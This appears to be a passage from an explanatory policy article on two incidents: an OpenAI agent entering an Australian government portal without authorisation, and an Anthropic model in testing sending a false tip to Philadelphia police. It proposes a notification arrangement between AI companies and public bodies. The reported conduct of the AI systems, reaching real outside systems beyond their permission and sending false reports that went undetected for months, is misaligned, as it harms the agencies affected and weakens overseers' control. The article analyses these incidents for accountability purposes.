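On 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. It promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences, and set up a local taskforce. Earlier that month, it had introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. Kwon's commitment to share partial information is the most relevant change for affected organisations because it directly addresses the 29-day wait.

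The Australian government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It set up its own taskforce, ordered a rapid review by government agencies and began examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome. Such a rule would put pressure on companies, but it wouldn't make government agencies check for incoming reports more often.

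Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without internet access, a model can't send another false tip from a test. Once Anthropic restores access, the outcome of another false tip will depend on whether the monitoring catches it within hours or takes months, as before.

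The Philadelphia police called on Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards but did not explain why their own system had treated the tip as spam. They should find out, because if the system rejects tips for being anonymous, it may also be rejecting genuine ones.

A reporting rule limited to cybersecurity would not have covered the Philadelphia case, because the police found no sign of a breach. The White House's disclosure requirement may not cover such cases either. Stan describes it as a duty to notify affected parties and fix security incidents, and a false tip sent through a public form may not count as a security incident.

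### A standing contact arrangement

AI companies and public bodies could agree in advance on who tells whom about an error, how quickly, and what the message contains. The two cases could help them work out what the agreement would need.

The company's deadline should start when a person confirms that a model has acted on a real outside system without permission, even if nobody yet knows the full extent. With a three-day deadline for a first notice, the company would have told Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and the police by 1 October, only six days earlier.

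A notice deadline alone would therefore have removed about a third of the Australian delay but less than a tenth of the Philadelphia delay. Faster detection would have cut the delays much more. If Anthropic had reliably checked its outgoing forms every week and then taken three days to notify the police, they would have waited at most ten days.

The first notice can be short. On 12 August, OpenAI could have written: "One of our AI agents entered your Medicare statistics portal without permission on 19 June. We don't yet know everything it read. Please call us on this number at any hour." The company should also give the exact time of the action, so the recipient can find it in its own records, and say when it will send more information. Both sides should keep their logs until the investigation ends.

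Public bodies would need an address that someone monitors around the clock, or at least a phone number for urgent cases. A national office could keep a directory of these contacts, because an AI company can't maintain a current one for every police department and benefits agency in the world. The directory should list two contacts for each body, one for security and one for the body's main work. A cybersecurity team could deal with a break-in at the Medicare portal, but someone in the homicide unit would need to know that a witness statement was false.

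If nobody replies to a company's emailed warning within a day, the company should phone, and if that fails it should contact the national office. In Australia, this would have got the email read only about half a day sooner. Most of the nine days passed after staff had seen it, so the agency also needs a rule about whom to tell next. It could tell the minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator as soon as it receives a credible report of a break-in, without waiting for its technicians to confirm the weakness.

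Recipients also need a way to check that a notice is genuine. A criminal could pretend to be OpenAI, claim that an agent had broken into a server and ask for access to investigate. Agencies should verify the sender by calling a number already in the directory, not one in the message. No company should ask for passwords or access in a first notice.

The two sides would also have to agree on when to tell the public. The tabled messages show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Taking a few days to coordinate is reasonable, particularly while a weakness remains unfixed, but the arrangement should set a deadline for disclosure. Otherwise a company and an agency both embarrassed by an incident could keep postponing the announcement.

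Finally, someone should test the arrangement. Twice a year, the national office could send each body a practice notice at an inconvenient time, such as the middle of the night, and measure how long the notice takes to reach the person who would have to act.
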